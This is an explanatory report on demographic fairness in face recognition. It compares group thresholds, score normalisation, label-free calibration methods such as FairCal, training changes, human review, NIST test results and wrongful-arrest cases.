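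The thresholds in Robinson's thesis suggest that the convenient method of estimating one adjustment for race and another for sex, then adding them, may fail, though those thresholds were chosen for accuracy. The women's threshold is higher than the men's by 0.020 among White people and 0.013 among Black people, but lower by 0.039 among Asian people. A single adjustment for sex would therefore move the threshold the wrong way for some groups.

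### Searches and watchlists

In a search, the person in the probe image and the people in the gallery may belong to different groups. Using the probe's group gives one threshold for the whole search. But the operator often has no record of the person in the probe, who may be a passer-by or someone in a crime-scene image.

The stored person's group is usually easier to find out. A police force could set a threshold for each watchlist entry in advance, without classifying passers-by. Robinson and colleagues give a known person on a blacklist as an example of someone whose group could plausibly be known. This approach would also give passers-by roughly the protection meant for their group. In Robinson and colleagues' data, the vast majority of errors were between people of the same subgroup, so a passer-by's false matches would mostly be with entries that carry that subgroup's threshold.

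A more exact system would set a threshold for every pair of groups. Eight groups make 36 pairs, counting each group paired with itself, and 50 groups make 1,275. Few operators would have enough data to set that many thresholds. Using the higher of the two people's thresholds is simpler, though it still requires knowing the probe's group.

None of these rules guarantees equal false alert rates, which also depend on who is in the gallery. In the earlier gallery with four times as many men as women, the operator could equalise the rates only by holding the men's FMR to a quarter of the women's, and it would have to change the thresholds whenever the gallery's make-up changed. It would also have to decide whether fairness means equal error rates per comparison or per search. For someone walking past a camera, the rate per search seems the better choice, because the search as a whole can lead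 to a stop.

### Claiming the looser threshold

An attacker could exploit separate thresholds by claiming to belong to a group with a lower one, so no operator should let people declare their own group. Stealing a passport from someone in such a group helps an impostor from another group only if the lower threshold outweighs the lower scores that people from different groups usually get when compared. The operator can test this by comparing members of each group with the stored photographs of every other group, using the threshold for the person in the stored photograph.

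If a system infers the group from the live image, an impostor could try to change their appearance until the classifier assigns them to the group with the lower threshold. Taking the group from the stored record avoids this. Applying the higher of the two thresholds when the record and the live image disagree also avoids it, but wrongly rejects more of the honest users whom the classifier puts in the wrong group.

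### Use in practice

None of the studies discussed here identifies a working system that sets its thresholds by race or sex. Grother and colleagues treat the idea as a proposal, and Liu and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese face recognition company SenseTime, describe industry systems as using one threshold in all settings. A vendor could adjust thresholds by group without disclosing it, so such systems may exist. The evidence for separate thresholds therefore comes from laboratory tests, where researchers already had a group label for every face.

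## The case for correcting the scores instead of the threshold

An operator can also rescale the scores and keep one threshold for everybody. Supporters of score normalisation think the raw score is the problem, because the same score can be strong evidence of a match for one pair of faces and weak evidence for another. With corrected scores, an analyst has one scale to learn, and an operator that wants to be stricter moves one threshold instead of looking up a new one for each group. Some versions work without data on anyone's race or sex while the system is running.

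### Normalising by person and by group

In Z-normalisation, the system compares a stored photograph with a cohort, which is a fixed collection of photographs of other people. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those impostor scores, and converts each later score s against that photograph to

s′ = (s − μ) / σ

Some people's photographs score high against nearly everyone else's. Z-normalisation corrects for this person by person. It compares each enrolled photograph with photographs of strangers, then replaces the raw score with the number of standard deviations it lies above the strangers' average. T-normalisation does the same for the probe, the photograph being checked.

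In the group version, μ_g and σ_g come from comparisons between strangers within group g, and all its members share them. With one threshold t, the system declares a match when

(s − μ_g) / σ_g ≥ t

and, because σ_g is positive, this is the same condition as

s ≥ μ_g + σ_g·t

So group normalisation makes the same decisions as separate thresholds of μ_g + σ_g·t. In the earlier two-group example, a threshold of 3.72 on normalised scores is equivalent to raw-score thresholds of 3.72 for group A and 4.22 for group B, and B's miss rate is again 3.8%. Anyone who objects to separate thresholds as unequal treatment should also object to group normalisation. The difference between groups is just harder to notice because the settings screen shows a single number.

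The same argument applies to any correction that uses an increasing function on each group's scores. It doesn't apply to searches without a threshold. If an investigator asks for the 50 most similar faces, normalising scores by each stored person's group can change the order of the list, whereas setting separate thresholds would not.

Normalisation also needs less data than setting a threshold from the extreme scores, because a few thousand comparisons give a good estimate of a mean and a standard deviation. But it assumes a particular shape for the tail. If impostor scores are normal and the target is 1 false match in 100,000, a 5% error in σ multiplies or divides the actual rate by about 2.5, and the rate can be further off if the tail isn't normal.

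### How well normalisation works

Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, compared nine methods on five published networks. They used two collections of photographs: VGGFace2, with 500 people in its test set, and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), with about 3,000 people in each of four ethnic groups. At the threshold that gave an overall false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, they measured unfairness as

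√(worst FMR / average FMR) × √(worst FNMR / average FNMR)

where the averages are geometric means over the groups. A value of 1 means that all groups have the same error rates. These are some of the results for ethnicity on VGGFace2:

| Method | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | AdaFace | MagFace | DALIFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3.81 | 4.01 | 1.93 | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| Z-normalisation by person, mixed cohort | 1.61 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 3.13 |
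| Z-normalisation by person, cohort from the person's own group | 1.59 | 1.36 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 1.67 |
| Normalisation by group | 2.52 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 1.86 | 2.46 |
| Platt scaling by group | 2.66 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.98 |

Ordinary Z-normalisation helped one weak network a lot but had little effect on the others or made them worse. Its cohort mixes all groups, so μ and σ mostly describe how a person scores against people who look very different from them. Restricting the cohort to the person's own group worked much better, though it made MagFace less even. Between women and men, normalisation by group brought all five networks closer to equality, from 1.20–1.65 to 1.04–1.18.

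The share of genuine pairs accepted changed by less than a percentage point for every method in the table. The paper's conclusion that none of its methods reduces accuracy is too strong, because one that combines genuine and impostor scores cut acceptance from 89.7% to 86.8% on one version of RFW. The fairness values are also noisy, because RFW has about 3,000 impostor pairs per group, which gives only about three expected false matches per group at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

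Linghu and colleagues also found that aligning the impostor scores can push the groups' genuine scores further apart. In an invented example, genuine scores average 0.70 in both groups. Impostor scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07 in the first group, and a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08 in the second. After normalisation, the genuine averages are 10.0 and 8.1. The groups' false match rates become closer, but their miss rates move further apart. Separate thresholds would have the same effect on groups whose genuine and impostor scores are separated by different amounts.

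Platt scaling tries to take both kinds of score into account. For each group it fits a curve that converts a score into a probability of a match,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_g·s − b_g))

choosing a_g and b_g to tell that group's genuine pairs from its impostor pairs. The curve rises with s, so a single cut-off on p is once more a threshold for each group. It can strike a different balance between false matches and misses, but it cannot equalise both if one group has poorer separation.

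The probabilities also depend on how common genuine pairs were in the calibration data. If half the pairs were genuine, a calibrated value of 90% means the score is nine times as likely for a genuine pair as for two strangers. Where only one comparison in 10,000 is genuine, the same score means the pair has about a 0.09% chance of being genuine. An operator has to redo this conversion for its own setting before showing anyone a percentage.

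### Corrections that need no labels

FairCal, from Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, replaces demographic groups with clusters of faces that the network itself finds similar. It works in three steps:

1. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the templates of a calibration set into 100 clusters.
2. For each cluster, FairCal takes the scores of all pairs with at least one image in it, and fits a curve from score to probability. The curve is a more flexible relative of Platt's.
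3. For a new pair, FairCal finds each image's cluster and reads the probability off that cluster's curve. If the clusters differ, it averages the two probabilities, giving more weight to the cluster with more calibration pairs.

Since the curves rise with the score, this amounts to a table of 5,050 thresholds, one for every pair of clusters.

Salvador and colleagues compared FairCal with two methods that use labels: separate thresholds and an "Oracle" that fits one curve per demographic group. The table shows results on Balanced Faces in the Wild at an overall false match rate (FMR) of 1%, for an older network (FaceNet) and a stronger one (ArcFace). The spread is the average distance of the eight subgroups' FMRs from the overall FMR, in percentage points.

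| Method | Genuine pairs accepted, FaceNet | Spread of FMR, FaceNet | Genuine pairs accepted, ArcFace | Spread of FMR, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, one threshold | 58.9% | 2.42 | 90.1% | 0.72 |
| Separate thresholds | 66.7% | 1.05 | 89.7% | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 67.6% | 0.77 | 90.4% | 0.83 |
| FairCal | 69.2% | 0.80 | 90.1% | 0.63 |

FairCal does as well on FaceNet as the methods that use everyone's race and sex. It barely changes anything on ArcFace, where the drop in spread from 0.72 to 0.63 is smaller than the variation between test runs. In the paper's most striking result, Black people go from having 15 times as many false matches as white people to 1.2 times as many, but this is at an overall false match rate of 5%. No operator would use a system that wrongly matched one stranger in 20.

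FairCal treats two nearly identical faces differently if they fall on either side of a cluster boundary. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) removes the boundaries. Its simplest version takes the midpoint m of the two templates, which marks roughly where the pair lies among all faces, and feeds it with the score into a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·m − c·s − b))

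If c is positive, this is a threshold on s that varies smoothly with m. A second version starts from one ordinary Platt curve for everybody. It measures how far m lies from its 20 nearest neighbours in the calibration data, predicts the Platt curve's error from that distance together with m and s, and adds the predicted error to the curve's probability.

*DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) also uses crowding. For each photograph, it finds the 128 most similar people in a reference set of 54,000 and measures how tightly their templates are packed. Strangers resemble one another more where templates are tightly packed, so it gives the same raw score less weight there. At the threshold that gave Caucasian faces an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the correction cut one network's FMR for African faces from 8.8 to 0.9 times the Caucasian rate. It overcorrected for Asian faces, cutting their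 FMR from 7.7 to 0.4 times the Caucasian rate. With the strongest network, the worst ratio fell from 6.7 to 1.7, and the share of genuine pairs accepted at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 within each group stayed at 99.6% on average.

The correction's effect depends heavily on the size of the reference neighbourhood. With 10 neighbours instead of 128, the first network's African rate was 0.03 times the Caucasian rate, and with 1,024 it was 4.9 times. Bultygov and colleagues ran these trials on the same photographs they used for their main results, so their second test set is the better guide to how 128 neighbours would perform on other photographs. On that set, the correction cut one network's worst ratio from 5.2 to 2.4.

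### Whether the tradeoff disappears

The FairCal paper presents the method as improving accuracy and fairness together. Its fairness claim leaves out equal miss rates because, under the impossibility theorems, no imperfect system can in practice have equal miss rates, equal false match rates and calibration within every group. This leaves open whether the improvement comes with more misses for some people.

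Overall accuracy can rise while one group does worse. In the two-group example with poorer separation in B, suppose the groups are equally large and the operator holds the overall FMR at 1 in 10,000. One threshold on the raw scores gives both groups a miss rate of 2.7%. Normalising the scores by group instead lowers the overall miss rate to 2.4%, but B's miss rate rises to 3.8% while A's falls to 1.1%.

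Something similar shows up in the tests of *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*. These results are for ArcFace on RFW at an overall FMR of 1%, with the gaps between ethnic groups in percentage points:

| Method | Uses labels when running | Genuine pairs accepted | Gap in misses | Gap in FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | No | 77.6% | 8.0 | 1.80 |
| Separate thresholds | Yes | 78.9% | 16.1 | 1.30 |
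| Normalisation by group | Yes | 78.6% | 17.8 | 1.27 |
| Oracle | Yes | 79.1% | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| FairCal | No | 80.1% | 9.3 | 1.57 |
| Adaptive Calibration, logistic | No | 80.1% | 6.7 | 1.60 |
| Adaptive Calibration, with crowding | No | 83.7% | 7.8 | 1.57 |

The two methods that most reduced the gap in false matches also doubled the gap in misses. The label-free methods raised acceptance more and left the gap in misses roughly unchanged, but they reduced the gap in false matches less. It is hard to tell how much less, because each test run had about 300 impostor pairs per group, and with that few pairs a system with no real gap would still show one of roughly 1.2 points by chance. Separate thresholds may therefore have removed nearly all of the true gap in false matches, and the label-free methods only part of it.

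Label-free corrections can nonetheless improve the separation between genuine and impostor pairs within a group, which group thresholds cannot do. A standard measure of separation is the chance that a random genuine pair outscores a random impostor pair. Group thresholds and group normalisation can't change this within a group because they never change the order of its scores. In all nine combinations of network and test set, they left the figure for the worst group unchanged. Adaptive Calibration uses the position of the faces as well as the score, so it can reorder pairs within a group. Its logistic version improved the separation of every group in five of the nine combinations, so some of its gain comes from extra information about where the network makes mistakes.

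That gain shrinks on better networks and larger tests. With ArcFace on Balanced Faces in the Wild, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, acceptance was 87.8% with raw scores. It was 87.9% with FairCal, with separate thresholds and with the crowding version of Adaptive Calibration, and 87.0% with the logistic version of Adaptive Calibration.

Conti and Clémençon (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Recognition Systems*, try to narrow both gaps at once by changing the templates. They average each training person's templates into a centroid and score photographs against the centroids of people of the same race. For each impostor score in a group, they find the share of that group's impostor scores that lie above it. The target is the score with the same share above it in a reference group, here Caucasians. They set targets for genuine scores in the same way, then train a small neural network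 to adjust the templates so that the new scores come close to their targets. The network needs race labels only during training.

On RFW, at an overall false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million, the new method cut the worst group's FMR from 3.8 to 2.4 times the average and its miss rate from 1.24 to 1.16 times. The overall miss rate went from 23.2% to 23.3%. PASS, an earlier method that uses race labels in training to strip racial information out of the templates, left the false match ratio at 3.4 and raised the overall miss rate to 43.8%. On a second test set, the new method halved the gap in false matches between darker and lighter skin, but at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 it raised the miss rate from 26.7% to 28.7%. Conti and Clémençon acknowledge that the groups' miss rates converge partly because Caucasians do worse. This is a milder form of the levelling down that critics object to in the worst-group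 ceiling.

### Whether clusters stand in for race

Clusters of similar faces largely follow demographic lines. Salvador and colleagues found separate clusters of Indian men with moustaches, Indian men without facial hair, blonde Caucasian women, and young Asian women with dark hair. Bultygov and colleagues found that, in every group, a face's neighbours were more often of its own race than of any other, although 55% of the neighbours of Caucasian faces were of other races.

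To close a gap between two racial groups, a correction has to lower one group's scores more than the other's on average, so it has to track race in some way. The operator no longer has to record anyone's race, but the system still treats the groups differently on average. The legal status of using a proxy for race is a separate question.

I find it more persuasive that the correction follows a face's actual risk of being confused with another, the same defence given earlier for harmless "wrong" labels. With group thresholds, a Black man whose face is distinctive to the algorithm must still meet the standard set for Black men in general.

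Developers still use group labels when they build the system. To choose their reference set, Bultygov and colleagues ran race and sex classifiers over a large collection and picked equal numbers from each group. Most of the improvement came from this balancing. With one network, Indian faces had 5.4 times the Caucasian FMR before it and 0.56 times after it. The correction also depends on which groups are in the calibration data. When 95% of the African pairs used to fit Adaptive Calibration were discarded, its probabilities for African faces became less accurate than those of a plain Platt curve. If a developer never checks who is in its calibration set, the correction could work worst for the people who most need it.

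### Strict thresholds and gallery searches

Most of the evidence for label-free calibration comes from false match rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, each ethnic group in the RFW test should average 0.3 false matches per run, so the measured gap between groups is often a single false match. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* warns against treating its figures at that rate as "precise deployment guarantees".

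Calibration at stricter settings also has little data to rely on. FairCal had about 23,500 pairs from RFW for 100 clusters, and each pair belongs to at most two clusters, so the average cluster had fewer than 500. Finding the score that gives a false match rate of 1 in a million from a curve fitted to 500 pairs requires extrapolation. Collecting more pairs would help, but a developer would need millions in each cluster to check the result, and there are more clusters than demographic groups.

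Only two of the methods have evidence at stricter thresholds, and both were tested on every available pair of photographs. Conti and Clémençon had roughly 50 million same-race pairs per group, enough to expect about 50 false matches in each group at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million. Their method narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it. Bultygov and colleagues compared each of 40,607 photographs with all the others, which gave 824 million impostor pairs. At an FMR of 1 in a million, their correction raised acceptance of genuine pairs from 94.7% to 95.3%. They don't report results by group at that threshold, so the test supports the method's accuracy there but doesn't show whether it is fair.

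All these experiments test one-to-one comparisons, and none reports false alerts from a gallery search. A search of a million faces may need a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, a hundred times lower than the lowest rate they tested. Correcting the scores would also change which candidate ranks first, and nobody has measured whether this puts the right person first more often or less often.

The indirect evidence for correcting scores is mildly encouraging. Grother and colleagues found no group difference in false positives for several search algorithms. Score adjustment may explain this, but that is unconfirmed because developers keep the details secret.

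Most of the methods can add little computation to each search, because an operator can work out a stored face's mean and standard deviation, cluster or crowding once, when it adds the photograph to the gallery. It can also pass the stored template through Conti and Clémençon's network at that point. The crowding version of Adaptive Calibration is harder to use, because it looks up neighbours for the midpoint of each pair. A search of a million faces would need a million look-ups, unless the system corrected only the highest-scoring candidates.

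## The case for changing the algorithm, the review or the use instead

Operators can use separate thresholds or corrected scores to get fairer results from an algorithm they already have. The UK Home Office has instead bought a more accurate algorithm for the police. Many police forces rely on officers to check each match before acting on it, and some civil liberties groups want the police to stop using face recognition.

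### Buying a better algorithm

A single threshold produced no errors for any group in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, a UK measurement institute. The Home Office plans to use the Idemia algorithm in a new national service for identifying people in crime footage.

The probe photographs showed 401 volunteers, drawn from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between women and men in three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. The right person always came first, with a score of at least 3,981, and no stranger scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores therefore gave a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100% and a false positive identification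 rate (FPIR) of 0% in every group. The figures leave out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, who scored as high against each other as two photographs of the same person usually do.

Outside that range, the groups differ:

| Group | FPIR, threshold 2,343 | FPIR, threshold 2,010 | TPIR, threshold 7,727 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.4% | 5.9% | 96.7% |
| Asian men | 1.9% | 6.7% | 98.3% |
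| Black women | 1.9% | 9.1% | 90.2% |
| Black men | 0.5% | 3.6% | 95.3% |
| White women | 0.5% | 3.2% | 94.3% |
| White men | 1.1% | 3.8% | 96.0% |
| Everyone | 1.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

At a threshold of 2,010, a search for a Black woman was nearly three times as likely to return a stranger as a search for a White woman. But the variation between the six groups was not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce variation this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), and the laboratory's limit was 5%. The test included only 60 Black women and 82 White women. Based on the published standard errors, a test of this size would detect a true gap of about seven percentage points between them 80% of the time, and smaller gaps less often.

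The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The observed variation at those settings was zero, but the laboratory's criteria would also have let it call the system equitable if the groups had differed, but not by a statistically significant amount. That criterion is weak because it is easier to meet when a tester recruits fewer people.

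Zero errors among 60 people is also consistent with a true error rate well above zero. By the 3/N rule of thumb, the FPIR for Black women could be as high as 0.5% if each of their roughly 590 searches is treated as independent, or 5% if only the number of people counts. The trend in the scores is more reassuring, since raising the threshold from 1,860 to 2,343 cut the overall FPIR from 10% to 1%. If the FPIR kept falling tenfold with each increase of that size, a threshold of 3,500 would produce a false alert in about 1 search in 25,000, though a larger gallery would produce more false alerts.

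Image quality is a bigger worry. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas the police will search with images from CCTV, dashcams and doorbells. With worse images, some true matches could score below the threshold of 3,500. If the police lowered the threshold to recover them, it could fall in the range where the groups differ.

Replacing an algorithm also takes time. UK police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's algorithm when the Home Office published a test of it, although several updates had come out since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A newer version is also not always fairer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* compares successive algorithms from eight companies in NIST's data. Idemia, Toshiba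 and Rank One Computing narrowed the gaps in false matches by region of birth, sex and age, while SenseTime's gaps widened.

### Training on the closest look-alikes

A developer can try to narrow the gap when it trains the network. Balancing the training photographs can help, but Linghu and colleagues found that it isn't enough. They trained one network on a set balanced between four ethnic groups and another on a larger, unbalanced set. On Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), false matches were equally uneven for both networks, with a Gini coefficient of 0.64. On Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), the coefficient was 0.44 for the network trained on the balanced set and 0.82 for the other.

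Standard training compares each photograph with a central point for each person in the training set. In use, however, the system compares photographs with one another, and false matches come from the few strangers who look most alike. Linghu and colleagues therefore add a second penalty. For a photograph a and another photograph p of the same person, it is

−log [ e^(s·cos(a, p)) / Σ e^(s·cos(a, x)) ]

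where cos is the similarity score. The sum runs over the person's other photographs in the training batch and the ten most similar strangers from the same ethnic group. With s set to 64, a stranger who scores 0.5 counts about 600 times as much as one who scores 0.4, so the penalty mostly pushes away the closest look-alikes.

| Test set and network | Genuine pairs accepted, standard training | Genuine pairs accepted, with penalty | Gini of FMR, standard training | Gini of FMR, with penalty |
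|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, smaller | 74.09% | 74.69% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| RFW, larger | 75.35% | 75.78% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| BFW, smaller | 76.57% | 77.39% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| BFW, larger | 77.95% | 79.89% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| VGGFace2, smaller | 87.03% | 87.24% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| VGGFace2, larger | 87.85% | 87.96% | 0.87 | 0.80 |

False matches and misses both became more even across groups in all six tests, and accuracy rose slightly. This is a better result than changing a threshold can achieve, since that only trades one error for the other. But a large gap remains in every test, and some of the gains are tiny. Moving a single false match from one group to another would produce a drop about as large as the first one in the table.

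When Linghu and colleagues included every stranger from the same group in the batch in the penalty, instead of only the closest ten, the smaller network's Gini coefficient on RFW rose to 0.82. Score normalisation did as well as the new training method on that network and test set, but it requires people's group labels while the system is running. The new method requires them only for training, but the largest public training sets have no reliable ethnic labels.

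### Relying on reviewers

The Home Office's *Summary* of the Cognitec test reports that the police are confident their training and practices "protect the public from the identified bias". A trained operator compares the images, and an investigating officer then checks any match. The argument is that if reviewers catch the false matches, it matters much less which group had more of them.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how many false matches reviewers catch. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality photographs of about 2,000 people and found the pairs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match. They sorted these pairs into three bands by how strict a threshold they would pass, and took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged nine of these false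 matches and three pairs showing the same person, all from one algorithm, without seeing its decisions.

The volunteer reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs showing different people in the loosest band (an FMR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000) and 21% in the strictest (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million). They also recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs, so such a review would reject a third of the true matches. The 67% may be too low, because most pairs in the test showed different people and the reviewers may have come to expect that.

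A stricter threshold makes the reviewer's job harder because it removes the easiest false matches first. The remaining pairs are the ones the algorithm scores as most alike, and people tend to find them alike too. Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings can therefore increase risks where an operator depends on human oversight. But the total number of mistakes still falls. If the reviewer error rates they report applied to every pair in a band, a threshold with an FMR of 1 in 1,000 would send reviewers 1,000 false matches from a million comparisons between strangers, and they would accept about 90. At 1 in 100,000, they would see ten and accept about two. The stricter threshold would cut final errors by a factor of about 40, compared with a factor of 100 for the algorithm's false matches alone.

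Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should test how well an algorithm works with its reviewers. This is sensible, but the evidence for a difference between algorithms is weak. Each algorithm supplied only three pairs of strangers per band, so an unlucky choice of faces could explain much of the variation.

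Earlier research doesn't settle how much protection human review gives. Edakoth and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers made a system worse by overruling correct decisions, and others in which trained examiners did better than ordinary people. A 2022 face-matching test used pairs chosen with the help of human judgements. It was easier for people than the strictest band of pairs selected by an algorithm.

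Even good review may not make the groups more equal. If reviewers catch 80% of false matches in every group, each group is left with a fifth of its false matches, and a group that had 6.4 times as many as another still has 6.4 times as many afterwards. People are generally better at recognising faces of their own race, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so a mostly white team of reviewers could widen a gap that the algorithm created.

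### When the police receive a fixed-length list

The police have no threshold to adjust when a search returns a fixed number of candidates, whatever their scores. A threshold has an effect only if the system can return a short list or an empty one. The National Physical Laboratory assumed that searches with crime footage would return up to 200 candidates.

Long lists also give reviewers many chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly accepted just 1% of strangers, and each judgement were independent, they would accept at least one false match from a list of 200 strangers 87% of the time.

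The people at risk here are those in the gallery, who may become suspects because they resemble somebody else. The laboratory calculated who came first in searches for people not in the gallery, assuming equal numbers of searches from each of the six groups. Without a threshold, Black women came first in 19% of searches and White men in 12%. With a threshold of 2,010, only 5% of searches returned anybody, and 29% of the top candidates were Black women and 8% were White men. The threshold made the distribution less equal but greatly reduced everyone's risk. A Black woman came first in about 1.5% of all searches instead of 19%, and a White man in 0.4% instead of 12%.

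The candidate list also depends on whom the police search for, because candidates tend to come from the same group as the person in the probe image. If a force searches mostly for Black suspects, most of the candidates will be Black, even if the algorithm has no bias.

### Not using face recognition at all

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, wants governments to ban police use of face recognition. Guariglia (2025) writes in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the group considers the technology too dangerous for the police "whether it is fully accurate or not", partly because officers misuse the results. Officers are supposed to treat a match as a lead, but Guariglia cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers arresting the most likely match without investigating first.

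By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine people wrongly arrested by US police after false face recognition matches. Yu and Wessler name 14 in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 in June. The true number is probably higher, since police don't always disclose that they used the software. Yu and Wessler's list doesn't include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque.

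Most of the known victims are Black, but several are white. Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Detectives compared her photograph with the suspect's and thought they looked similar, but never checked where she was when the frauds took place. Equalising the groups' error rates would do little for people like her.

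In at least seven cases, according to Yu and Wessler, police then showed a witness a set of photographs that included the software's candidate. The software had picked that person for looking like the suspect, and the people in the other photographs looked less like the suspect. A witness is therefore likely to choose the candidate, guilty or not, so the choice adds little independent evidence. A better algorithm or a larger gallery could make this worse by finding closer look-alikes. The published accounts don't give similarity scores, so readers can't tell whether a stricter threshold would have prevented any of these arrests.

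Supporters of police use reply that a ban would give up benefits. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The arrest figure doesn't show how many of those people were guilty, or how many the police would have caught anyway. The 15 known wrongful arrests also don't show that the technology does more harm than good.

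Rules on evidence might prevent many of the wrongful arrests without a ban. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio sue the detective who arrested him, and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI match, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Treating matches only as leads isn't enough, however. New York police already did so when they arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. The victim had picked him out of a photo line-up, which looked like corroboration. Detroit's rule, part of a legal settlement, addresses this by barring officers from seeking a warrant based on a match and a photo line-up alone.

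Another objection is that face recognition lets the state follow people around, which better evidence rules don't address. The Federation of American Scientists notes that people may avoid protests if they know the police can identify them, and a more accurate algorithm makes that fear more reasonable. This is a strong argument against scanning crowds, but a weaker one against searching custody photographs for a robbery suspect. More than 20 US jurisdictions have banned police use outright, while Maryland allows it only for certain serious crimes, and Montana and Utah require a warrant.

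## How large the differences are in NIST's tests

The best algorithms now make very few mistakes. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2026) reports that the top algorithm in NIST's search test missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in a gallery of more than 10 million, at a threshold that gave a false alert in 1 in 1,000 searches. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), whose algorithm the UK Home Office has chosen, announced top results in the same test.

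In a talk that June, *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST described adding a 2004 self-portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people. Current algorithms could find it from a photograph taken ten years later in full profile. But the slides also report another search test in which, at a single threshold, about 1 search in 500 produced a false alert for East European women, compared with 1 in 16 for East Asian women.

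### How NIST measures the gaps

NIST keeps its test photographs private, so nobody can tune an algorithm to them. It measures false matches by comparing good portraits of two people of the same sex, age band and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of pairs at over a billion. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, about 1 in 33,000, then calculates the rate in each of the 50 groups.

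In its demographic tables, NIST measures miss rates and false match rates on different photographs and at different thresholds. For misses, it compares ordinary airport pictures with good portraits, uses a stricter threshold set for an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000, and breaks the results down only by region of birth. Anyone choosing between thresholds would want a group's false match and miss rates at the same setting, but a buyer can't get that by combining the two tables.

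### From 2019 to the current table

Grother and colleagues' 2019 study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration application photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false matches, and East Europeans the fewest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the most false matches.

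Accuracy has since improved. The Federation of American Scientists says that by January 2025 the best algorithm missed 0.13% of genuine pairs of good photographs at an FMR of about 1 in 33,000, and that the error rate had fallen by a factor of three since 2020. False match rates still differed widely between groups. In NIST's table of March 2025, the top algorithm had an FMR of about 1 in 15,000 for East European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. Before rounding, the second rate was 358 times the first.

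The ratio of 358 is so large mostly because several smaller gaps multiply. On average across the ten best algorithms, West Africans had 23 times as many false matches as East Europeans, women had 4.6 times as many as men, and people over 65 had 2.9 times as many as people aged 20 to 35. The product of these three ratios is about 300. The 358 compares much narrower groups than the 2019 study's "10 to more than 100", so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has grown.

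The overall rate of 1 in 33,000 is also a poor guide to the rate in any group, since even the East European men had about twice that rate. If the 50 groups counted equally, one group at 1 in 50 would alone raise the average to 1 in 2,500, so the overall figure must come from a different mix of pairs, presumably including many pairs of people who look nothing alike.

Grother's 2026 slides show the same pattern in two named algorithms, at the same overall FMR:

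- An algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.
- An algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk, which Grother presents as the most accurate of December 2020, reached about 1 in 150 at the worst point on its chart. It is one of the Chinese algorithms with low false match rates on Chinese faces.

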